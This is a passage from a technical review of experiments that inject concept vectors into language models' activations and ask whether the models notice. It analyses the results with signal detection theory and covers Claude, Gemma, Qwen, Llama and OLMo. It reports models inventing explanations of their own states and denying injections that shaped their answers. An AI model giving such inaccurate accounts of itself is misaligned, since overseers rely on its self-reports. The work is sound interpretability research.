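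Let δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v. On clean trials s has a mean of 0 and a variance of δ. On injected trials its mean is αδ and its variance is the same. Dividing the gap between the means by the standard deviation, √δ, gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is d′ for the ideal detector, so k = √δ.

Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A vector of length 2 gives k = 0.2 along the first direction and k = 2 along the second. With λ = 2.5, the detection threshold is 12.5 in the first direction and 1.25 in the second, although the vectors are equally long. This kind of difference could help explain why Gemma did not detect longer concept vectors more often than shorter ones.

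Fonseca Rivera and Africa draw two predictions from the formula and test them on models that they trained to detect injections.

- **A sharp strength threshold.** With the false positive rate fixed, detection should rise quickly once α√δ passes a certain level. "Sharp" is relative, since in the worked example α has to triple for detection to go from 11% to 89%. The curve they measured, with detection rates of 0%, 56% and 94% at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2, is steeper than the formula allows: a curve through the last two points would give about 29% at 0.5 and 10% false positives.
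- **Dependence on direction as well as size.** A filter built for one family of vectors should miss equally long vectors that point elsewhere. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors with a similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors got detection rates of 64% to 96%, and those below 0.3 got 0% to 9%.

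The second result supports the idea of a learned filter, but the training data included random vectors as examples to deny, so the 0% for random directions is partly due to that training. The test also does not show whether injections are easier to detect in quiet directions than in noisy ones.

A single filter fits the untrained Gemma model less well. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected readily, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. Reversing the vector reverses its effect on s, so a filter that fires only on high values of s should respond to at most one direction. A detector that ignores the sign of s could respond to both, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that such a detector is the right test when the sign of the injection is unknown.

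Detection is also harder when the injected concept isn't specified in advance. Suppose the model checks for 500 concepts, each with its own independent filter, and answers "yes" if any filter fires. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.6%, each filter needs a criterion of about 4.2 instead of 2.5. With k = 1.25, the detection threshold rises from 2 to about 3.4.

### What zero false positives can establish

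Many injection experiments report no false positives at all. If the true false positive rate is π, the chance of seeing none in n independent clean trials is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest rate that remains plausible when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. At 95% confidence the limit is

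π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials, none with a false positive | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from such a result that a treatment is harmless. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's figure of 0% comes from 125 clean trials, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. The model in the worked example has a true rate of 0.6%, and it would produce no false positives in 100 clean trials slightly more than half the time. The upper limit also applies only to the prompt the researcher used, and even changing the trial number can cause false positives in Gemma.

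We can't calculate d′ when a rate is zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares two common remedies. One replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the count of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials, for both injected and clean trials. In Hautus's simulations, the log-linear rule was usually less biased, and it always underestimated d′.

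Neither remedy supplies the missing information. If a model reports half of the injections and has no false positives, the log-linear rule gives d′ ≈ 2.6 with 100 trials of each kind and d′ ≈ 3.3 with 1,000.

One of the largest reported improvements in detection came when Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction linked to refusing requests. At α = 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 after the removal, but its value before depends on the true false-positive rate behind the observed 0%. If that rate was 0.5%, d′ was about 1.3 and sensitivity improved. If it was 0.05%, d′ was about 2.05 and sensitivity got slightly worse. If it was about 0.12%, sensitivity stayed the same and Gemma only became more willing to say "yes". Showing that the rate was below 0.12% would take about 2,600 trials without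 an injection and without a false positive.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is that strong injections produce garbled answers that are neither "yes" nor "no". Under the formula, detection approaches 100% as α rises and stays there. But when Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model factual questions at a strength of 32, 55% of its answers were incoherent.

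Experiments on human vision allow for occasional failures at high intensity with a small constant, the lapse rate. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, for example, limits it to 1%. A language model's output breaks down much more often than that, and increasingly so as injection strength grows. If breakdown affects 5% of answers at α = 2, 30% at 3 and 80% at 4, the worked example's rates of coherent "yes" answers become 48%, 63% and 20%. If the judge counts garbled answers as "no", the miss rate falls and then rises as strength increases. If the judge drops them, the original curve is unchanged, provided that breakdown is equally likely whichever answer the model would have given.

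The formula also cannot distinguish evidence of an injection from yes-bias. If the vector pushes the model towards "yes" by an amount bα regardless of the question, the curve becomes Φ((k + b)α − λ), which has the same shape. Dong and colleagues showed that adding a vector to a model's activations can shift its criterion. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13. Clean trials cannot reveal such a bias because they contain no vector.

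The criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to change the models' response bias reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons but d′ in only three. Even the presence of a sentence about the frequency of each kind of text shifted the criterion. Lindsey's prompt contains a similar sentence about injections.

The spread of the evidence may also differ between trials with and without an injection. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. Raising the temperature changed measured sensitivity as well as the criterion. If injected trials had a standard deviation of 1.5 in the worked example, detection at α = 0.5 would be 11% instead of 3%. The threshold would stay at 2, and misses would still fall steadily as injection strength rises.

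Finally, k differs between concepts. At the same layer and strength, Gemma reported 66.1% of injections for the concepts that Macar and colleagues classed as successes and 8.8% for the rest. Averaging over concepts can make a model look less consistent than it is. Suppose half the concepts have a threshold of 1 and half have a threshold of 3, with λ = 2.5. At α = 2, the model reports the first group 99% of the time and the second 20%. It answers quite consistently for each concept, but the 60% average makes it look as if every concept were near its threshold.

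## The first experiments, on Claude models

In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the standard trial on nine of the company's publicly released Claude models. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The concepts were 50 randomly chosen words, including "dust", "sadness", "xylophones" and "algorithms". For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials with random words from the list and had the model write 100 tokens in each. A success rate of 20% is about 10 successes in 50, so the true rate could easily be as low as 11% or as high as 33%. The 20% is also the best result from a search over many combinations, and the top result of such a search tends to be partly luck. But luck cannot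 explain the gap between injected and clean trials, since the true false positive rate is probably below 3%.

### From denial to garbled text

At low strengths, the models typically answered as they do on trials with no injection and denied detecting an injected thought. Lindsey accepts that these injections may have been too weak to notice. But some concepts went unreported even at strengths that were enough for others, and he considers this a more genuine failure of introspection. In signal detection theory, both are cases of an injection below the concept's detection threshold. A concept that adds less evidence per unit of strength has a higher threshold, and the model's output may break down before the injection reaches it.

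Sometimes a model denied the injection in words that the injection had plainly influenced. With "ocean" injected, one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." So a vector can be strong enough to change what a model writes without the model reporting it. Lindsey allows that the model may have detected the concept but been kept from saying so by something else, such as a tendency to refuse. Gemma's detection rate jumped when Macar and colleagues removed a refusal direction, which fits this idea, although Gemma may only have become more likely to say "yes".

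In one success, at strength 2 with "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 immediately said that it detected a thought about constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper". With "poetry" it was more hesitant. It suggested that the thought was about language or perhaps poetry, then said it might not have detected an injection and might only have become more sensitive because it was expecting one. In another example, Lindsey made a vector from a passage written in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting.

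Lindsey picked the capital-letters example by hand, though he says such cases were not hard to find. He also warns that only the report of an injection and the name of the concept can be checked. The model may have made up the rest of an answer, including its descriptions of how the thought felt and the emotional reactions it claimed to have when he injected "shutdown" or "appreciation".

The judge's criteria for a report were a little lenient. Its instructions accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the concept, but a model could write that merely because the vector made it more likely to talk about the concept. Any such answers are weaker evidence than a plain "yes, I detect an injected thought".

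At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the model's responses. "Dust" and "poetry" both produced successes at strength 2, but stronger injections of "dust" led the model to write "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it were looking at some. Stronger injections of "poetry" produced "I find poetry as a living breath", which doesn't address the question. With "vegetables", the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it were human. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

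The judge fails all of these answers. It also fails "Yes, I detect a" followed by the concept, because that wording suggests sensing a physical object. The success rate therefore falls at high strengths even if the model still detects the injection, and the answers no longer show whether it does.

Strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied for the most successes, and the best strength varied by concept. These results don't show how many concepts the model can report at all. If the same 20% of words succeeded at both strengths, the model may be unable to report the other 80%, but if different words succeeded at each, it could report up to 40% of the list at one strength or the other.

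These rates also do not give a detection threshold, because they average over concepts and count only reports that correctly name the injected concept. The experiment could at best place a concept's threshold within a factor of two, since each strength was double the one before (1, 2, 4, 8).

### The best layer

At strength 2, Opus 4.1's success rate peaked sharply at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The other models usually peaked in the second half too, though not always as sharply.

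It is hard to say why that layer works best. Lindsey injected each vector at the layer it came from, so the peak could mean that the model represents concepts most clearly there, or that the layers just after it are the best at detecting something out of place. The lengths of raw vectors can also vary a lot between layers, so α = 2 may be a larger change at some layers than at others. Lindsey tried all four strengths at each layer, so he would not have missed a good layer merely because strength 2 was wrong for it. But the sharpness of the peak at strength 2 is less informative, because a neighbouring layer might do nearly as well at another strength.

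When a concept was injected at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injection, or reported one only after writing the word, as in the "amphitheaters" answer. This is probably because a late injection leaves the model few layers to detect anything unusual before it starts its answer. The injection can still make the word more likely, which takes little further computation, and the model can then notice the word in its own output.

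Two other experiments in the study show that the best layer also depends on the task. In the first, Lindsey injected a concept at strengths up to 16 while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At intermediate strengths and within a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could do both, so the injection had not simply replaced the sentence in the model's processing. The best layer was again the one two thirds of the way through.

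In the second experiment, Lindsey wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" vector over the text before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. Injecting it before the reply worked best at a layer slightly past the model's halfway point, and was ineffective at the layer two thirds of the way through, which was best for the other tasks. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for the different tasks.

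### Random and negated vectors

A random vector has no concept to name, so injecting one tests whether any sufficiently large disturbance will produce a report. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 reported any of them, and even then it reported only 9 in 100. It reported concept vectors more often than that at a quarter of the length.

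The model reported an injected thought nine times when given random vectors but never in 100 clean trials, so a meaningless disturbance does sometimes lead to a false report. But the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the main result, because concept vectors are much easier to detect than random vectors of the same length. We would expect this if the detector is more sensitive in some directions than others.

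Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. At strength 4, these were about as effective as the originals, even though a reversed "bread" vector, for example, has no obvious meaning. The words the model named in response to random and reversed vectors followed no clear pattern. They included "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey suspects the model made them up.

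The reversed vectors are some of the best evidence that detection and identification are separate abilities, because the model could report that something was there without being able to say anything sensible about it. Like the Gemma experiments that injected vectors in both directions, they are also evidence against the idea that detection relies on a filter that responds only to high values. Opus 4.1 had similar overall detection rates for the original and reversed vectors, but this does not show that it detected the same concepts in both directions.

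Lindsey's tentative explanation is that the model has some mechanism for detecting anomalies, which responds when activations differ from what is expected in the context. He adds that it may work only in certain directions, since some concepts are easier to detect than others. It also can't simply compare activations with a fixed normal value, because what is normal depends on the prompt.

### A push towards "yes"

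To check for a bias toward "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were about the world, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and half about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often. Its answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2.

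This rules out a strong bias towards "yes" from the injection, but a moderate one could go unnoticed. The model is very unlikely to answer "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. If it would do so once in 10,000 trials, an injection that tripled the odds would raise this to three times in 10,000, a difference too small to notice.

Another of Lindsey's prompts suggests that a push of about that size might exist. He asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that he might inject anything. The model said "yes" on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% with one, at strength 2 and the best layer, so the injection nearly tripled the odds. Yet only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection seemed to reflect the concept. In one, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure". Lindsey takes this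 to mean that explaining the experiment helps the model detect injections, and that the model has a little of this ability even without the explanation.

The other 19 "yes" answers are harder to interpret. The model may have detected an anomaly without identifying it, as with the reversed vectors. Or the injection may have pushed the model towards "yes" when its answer was already uncertain.

Even if the effect was only a push toward "yes", a push of this size would not account for the main result. Suppose the true false positive rate in the standard trial is 3%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the 100 clean trials. Tripling the odds would raise the rate of "yes" answers to about 8%, but Opus 4.1 both said "yes" and named the right concept on 20% of trials. This calculation assumes that every vector pushes equally hard. If a few concepts push much harder than the rest, they could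 produce more of the successes.

A better control would use questions that the model is less certain about, or that are more like the real one. For example, Lederman and Mahowald later asked their models whether *another* model had received an injection.

Lindsey also tested whether the vector could cause a false "yes" indirectly. A vector for bread, for example, makes the model more likely to talk about bread, but the original prompt gives it an opportunity to do so only if it claims to have detected a thought, so it might say "yes" for that reason. He added a line asking the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which allowed it to mention bread after either answer. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials (9 trials), about the same rate as before. The model's tendency to talk about the injected concept therefore does not seem to explain its reports. The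 test doesn't rule out that the vector directly makes "yes" more likely, because the extra line would not prevent that.

Two simpler prompts, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?", are less informative. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 said much more often than the other models that they were thinking about the injected concept. But Lindsey says a model might give that answer just because it has an impulse to mention the concept.

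### Which concepts and which models

Lindsey compared five kinds of concept in Opus 4.1 (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs), with 50 examples of each. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but had some success with every kind.

He ran this comparison only at strength 2, so it doesn't show whether the model is worse at detecting concepts such as countries or just needs them injected more strongly. A kind of concept whose best strength is 4 would have a low detection rate at strength 2, even if the model could report it as often as any other kind at its best strength. Abstract nouns may also have longer vectors. In Gemma, longer vectors were no easier to detect, but Claude may differ.

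To compare models, Lindsey took each one's best layer and strength and subtracted its false positive rate from its rate of correct reports. This correction is sensible even though false positives don't involve naming the right concept. A model could say "yes" on 40% of all trials, with or without an injection. If the vector then supplied the right word on injected trials, the model would have a success rate of 40% even if it couldn't detect injections. Subtracting the false positive rate reduces its score to zero.

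Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest scores. Lindsey takes this as a sign that introspection may improve as models become more capable, but among the other models there was no strong relation between capability and score. Two models from the same company and generation are weak evidence of a trend, because they share much besides their capability. Lindsey also acknowledges that Claude models differ in too many ways for him to say what causes the differences in performance.

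Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to behave as assistants. This further training clearly matters. Lindsey tested some models that had been through only the first stage. They generally had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero.

He also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusing requests and does not release. Some of these had high false positive rates as well. In its false positives, the helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant". But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported injections significantly more often than they gave false positives. Some of the older public models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better.

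So a model can score low because it tends not to answer "yes", even if it can detect the injection. The public models' perfect record on clean trials may have the same cause. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts will make no false reports, but it will also fail to report many injections that it otherwise might have.

### Newer Claude models

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since released others, including Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The experiment requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat it on any of these models. They have instead used open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviews a year of such work and calls the results "fairly messy". He argues that other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, and that researchers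 with special access must now show that their own models are different.

Anthropic researchers returned to injected thoughts in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model. As in the forced identification test, they wrote the model's claim that it had detected a thought, and the model only had to name it.

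Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", one of the two favourites of the helpful-only Opus 4. The researchers then injected directions found with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, this method finds the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to write that token at some point. They injected one direction at a time over the whole of the user's message, and the model named the right concept in most trials. The injection didn't make the model say the word immediately. When they injected "lightning", for example, the word became likely only at the point in the answer where the model had to name the thought.

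The same researchers also made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into a combination of 16 of the Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they scaled both parts to the same length, injecting the combination led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting the pure lens directions did. Injecting the remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength.

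This matters for how we measure injection strength. If the share of variance is also the share of squared length, the useful part of a typical concept vector is only about a quarter as long as the whole. Most of the injected vector would then do little to help the model name the concept, and two vectors of equal length may differ in how much of the useful part they contain. The same might be true of detection, but this experiment can't show it because the researchers wrote the model's "yes" themselves.

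## Repeat experiments on open-weight models

Researchers have repeated the detection experiment on open-weight models, with conflicting results. Lederman and Mahowald found that two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, report injections. Macar and colleagues found the same in the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. The "B" in these names stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But when Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters whether anything had altered their computation, none did better than chance.

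### Two very large models

Lederman and Mahowald kept Lindsey's prompt but added 771 common nouns to his 50 words. In Qwen, they injected each of the 821 concepts once at every combination of 15 layers and five strengths from 3.5 to 6, for a total of 61,575 injections. In Llama, they tested eight layers and nine strengths from 3 to 11. Their main Llama results come from the 26,272 injections at strengths 7 to 10. One trial per combination is too few to find the detection threshold of any single concept, but it gives precise averages.

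The researchers kept an injection strength only if at least 5% of answers at every layer were coherent and the detection rate at the best layer reached 25%. All five strengths used with Qwen met both conditions.

| Strength | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | At least 25% detection at the best layer. At strength 6, coherence collapses from layer 80 upwards | Less than 25% detection even at the best layer |
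| 7 to 10 | Not tested | At least 25% detection at the best layer. Coherence drops sharply at late layers |
| 11 | Not tested | Almost no coherent answers |

Values of α aren't comparable between models, so Llama's higher values don't mean it is less sensitive than Qwen. As α rises, Llama goes through the same stages as Claude.

The selection rule raises Llama's average detection rate by dropping the strengths at which the model rarely reported anything. The coherence requirement is very loose, allowing up to 95% of the answers at a layer to be unusable. The detection rates exclude those answers, so at late layers they may be based on a small and unusual subset.

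Detection depended heavily on the layer. Averaged over the retained strengths, Qwen's rate ran from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30, and Llama's from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 clean trials and Llama 50, so their true false-positive rates could be as high as 10% and 6%. Detection at the worst layers may therefore be no higher than the false-positive rates. Detection at layer 30 is clearly higher, but the exact height of Qwen's peak is uncertain because the same paper, when comparing this prompt with a variant, gives Qwen's rates for layers 20 to 80 as 19.0% to 36.6%.

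Layer 30 is about a third of the way through Qwen, which has 94 layers, and a quarter of the way through Llama, which has 126. Claude Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since Lindsey counted only answers that also named the concept. Qwen named the right concept most often at layer 70 (13.9%), which is closer to Lindsey's result. But Llama's best layer for naming the concept was still 30 (12.9%), so scoring can't explain all of the difference.

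### Apples

When Qwen reported an injection and named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 answers). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. It may be a default word for Qwen, which gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" with no injection. That doesn't explain Llama's "apple" guesses, because Llama gives the word a probability of only 0.01% in reply to the same request. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words.

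Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then they guess. They argue that if the models had some access to the content, their wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept.

The scoring weakens this argument. The judge was told to be very lenient and to accept anything close in meaning, such as "cold" when the concept was "snow". Near misses therefore counted as correct, which left only unrelated guesses as errors and inflated the rates of correct naming. Still, a model with good access to the content would hardly say "apple" so often.

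Another experiment in the paper also separates detection from identification. Lederman and Mahowald ran Qwen again but stopped the injection at the end of the user's question, so that the vector no longer pushed the model directly towards the concept word as it wrote. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often at layers 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40 there was no significant difference. Qwen can therefore report an injection that has already stopped. This doesn't rule out a yes-bias, because the altered activations from the prompt still affect the answer through attention.

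They also counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept, using injections at layers 20 to 35. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. In many answers, Qwen reported the injection in the first word, long before naming anything. Perhaps Qwen reports an injection, guesses "apple" by default, and names the right concept only if the vector has had enough time to override that default.

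Another experiment replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points and its rate of correct naming by up to 17.7. The increase in naming is unsurprising because the word was already in the conversation. When nothing was injected, an unexplained word like "Bread." in its own reply never led either model to report an injection, so the models were not just responding to odd text.

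### Hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, asked unrelated questions whose answer is "no" while injecting concepts. They used the ten concepts each model detected most often, which makes this a demanding test. Of the 18 questions Qwen answered correctly without an injection, 17 got a "yes" less than 3% of the time during injection. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. Llama also had one exception, "Do snakes have eyelids?", at 11.2%.

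The results were much less reassuring when the questions resembled the real one. These prompts kept the announcement that something would happen on half of the trials, but asked about something the model couldn't truthfully confirm:

- **Another model.** Qwen or Llama read a transcript of the standard trial with a different model and had to judge whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, both said "yes" about as often as they did about themselves.
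- **Hands.** The user claimed to be able to give Qwen the sensation of having hands. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said it could feel them 29% of the time.
- **A cow.** The question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said "no" without an injection. With one at layer 30 and strength 6, it said "yes" in 16.3% of its coherent answers.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the apparent detections at many layers may come from a bias toward answering "yes" that is specific to this kind of prompt. They think detection is genuine at the layers where the model says "yes" about itself more often than about anything else. For example, Qwen reported 30–60% of real injections at the settings used for the cow question.

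But comparing these percentages can mislead, because the same push towards "yes" can raise the percentage more for one question than for another. Suppose that without an injection Qwen would claim to have hands once in 1,000 trials and to detect a thought once in 100. A push strong enough to raise the first rate to 29% would raise the second to about 80%, which is higher than the rate Qwen reached. Thirty trials without an injection are too few to show whether the two rates start this far apart. The answers to the unrelated questions show that the push isn't equally strong for every question, but not how strong it is for questions about injected thoughts.

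In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion from the question about another model. At early layers, Qwen answered "yes" far more often about itself than about the other model, and they took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdraw that interpretation in the latest version. The prompt about the other model included a transcript, which made it much longer. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt that presented the transcript as its own conversation, its "yes" rate fell to about the rate for the other model.

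Lederman and Mahowald then shortened the question about another model by asking Qwen about a second participant called "Chat". Qwen said "yes" much more often than it had to the longer question, though often still less than when asked about itself. Some difference between self and other may remain, but they no longer rely much on it. The result also weakens the basis for their choice of layers. They picked the settings for the word-counting experiment because Qwen said "yes" much less often about the other model at those settings, and prompt length seems to explain much of that gap.

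### Strength and layer in Gemma

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B at strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Gemma correctly reported and named concepts most often with α = 4 at layer 37 of 62. At that setting, it detected 38.2% of injections and gave no false positives. The detection rate comes from 50,000 injections, 100 for each concept, so choosing the best setting can't have inflated it much. At α = 2, the detection rate was 10.8%, and Gemma reported and correctly named 4.6% of the concepts.

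The best strength is harder to interpret than the rise from 2 to 4. Because the judge counted garbled answers as "no", a strength of 8 could score worse than 4 even if the model detected the injections equally well.

Gemma detected injections most often at middle layers, but its forced identification rate kept rising towards the late layers. Late injections had a similar effect on Opus 4.1, probably because they leave few layers for detection. Qwen's results also fit this pattern, since it detected injections best at layer 30 and named them correctly most often at layer 70.

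There was also little sign that the concepts Gemma detected easily were easier for it to name. Detection and identification rates were positively correlated across concepts only for injections at middle-to-late layers. Macar and colleagues infer that the two abilities rely on mostly separate mechanisms, which may overlap at some layers.

### When the ability appears in training

Gemma's base version, which was trained only to predict text, showed no sign of detection. It reported an injected thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with injections at strengths up to 4, no more often than on trials without an injection (42.3%).

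Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B to find out when the ability appears, since its developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. OLMo first learned to predict text, then learned to imitate example answers during supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed, using pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

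The model first detected injections after DPO, when its false positive rate fell to about zero. Macar and colleagues then further trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 pairs of answers, varying the training method. They tested each version at layer 25 and α = 4.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Published version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
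| Published version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further training with DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Further training on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with all the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between a better and a worse answer seems to matter most. Training on the preferred answers alone did not help, and neither did training on pairs with random preferences. The subject of the answers mattered much less. Training on pairs from a single area, such as mathematics, computer code or safety, always gave a positive score, from +3.8 to +14.9, although none of these areas is obviously related to injected thoughts.

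The negative scores are odd, because a model that cannot detect injections should score about zero. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo said "yes" less often on trials with an injection than on clean trials. This may be partly because the judge counts garbled answers as "no". If a model says "yes" on many clean trials, injections that garble its answers will turn some of those into "no" and push the score below zero. This can't happen to a model that never says "yes" on clean trials. Some of the improvement after DPO could therefore come from the model saying "yes" less readily, although this can't account for a score above zero.

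The effect is also small. After DPO, the published OLMo reported and correctly named only 3.5% of injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base version, their best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the version Google released. Preference training can evidently produce some ability to detect injections, but something else in Google's training must add a lot more.

### Eight models at chance

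Ferrara's experiment resembles Lindsey's but doesn't use a concept vector. The model receives a question from a standard benchmark, such as a school mathematics problem. While it reads the question, Ferrara changes its activations at some point, for example by multiplying them by a constant, setting them to zero or replacing them. He then asks the model whether its computation changed, how sure it is, where the change occurred and what kind of thing changed. In matching clean trials, he gives the model the same benchmark question and leaves its activations unchanged.

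The study contains over 78,000 measurements, but the detection results use fewer trials because many measurements concern other questions or controls and some answers were unreadable. Each pair below consists of one altered and one clean trial, both with a usable answer.

| Test | Models | Pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the strength at layer 16 | 2 | 11,216 | 0.004 |
| All models at layer 16 | 8 | 508 | 0.000 |
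| Other layers and components | 3 | 1,113 | 0.022 |

For the largest test, Ferrara also gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models got about 0.5007. Ferrara also tested how large their true advantage over guessing could be, and put it below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, which would be useless in practice.

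That precision applies only to the two models in the strength test, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Results for the other six come mainly from the 508 pairs, and two of those models contributed only 10 and 12 pairs. Even the tiny positive result for Qwen and Mistral depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Counting them as no evidence of a change, instead of excluding them, lowers d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, because altered trials produced more unreadable answers.

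The strength test multiplied the activations at layer 16 by various factors. Ferrara planned to use it to estimate how well models detect changes too weak to affect their output, which would help separate real detection from side effects of the damage. He reports no such estimate because the overall detection rate was too close to the false positive rate to divide into these two parts, and he had not yet run a check that the method requires. The study therefore gives no detection curve to compare with Gemma's.

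#### Was there anything to report?

Despite this null result, the changes left a trace in the activations that lasted into later layers. Ferrara found it by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell altered trials from clean ones. At layer 16, the probes were right on 95.8% of new trials in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors on 48 new trials in either model.

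But a probe has an easier task than the model. It is trained on 144 labelled examples of the change it has to recognise, and it reads an average over the whole prompt, whereas the model gets no examples and must answer from whatever information reaches the end of the prompt.

Ferrara also checked that his method could detect correct reports. He trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes of this general kind and tested it on 100 altered and 100 clean trials, using directions it hadn't seen in training. It got all 200 right. This shows that a seven-billion-parameter model can learn to make such reports and that the scoring would pick them up. But in the altered trials, Ferrara replaced the activations on the first three tokens with a random direction, which may be easier to detect than the change of scale in the strength test.

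#### A constant answer with varying confidence

In the eight-model test, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave usable answers on 94 altered and 96 clean trials, all reporting no change, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on clean ones. Confidence alone separates the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). If confidence is normally distributed, as in standard signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

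The yes/no answer may hide some sensitivity because the criterion for saying "yes" is too high for the model ever to meet. Ferrara similarly distinguishes between the answer and the model's confidence in it. Some caution is needed because this was the strongest result among eight models. Disturbed activations might also make a model less confident about anything, including the benchmark question. One would need to compare the model's confidence in other answers before concluding that it had registered something about its own state.

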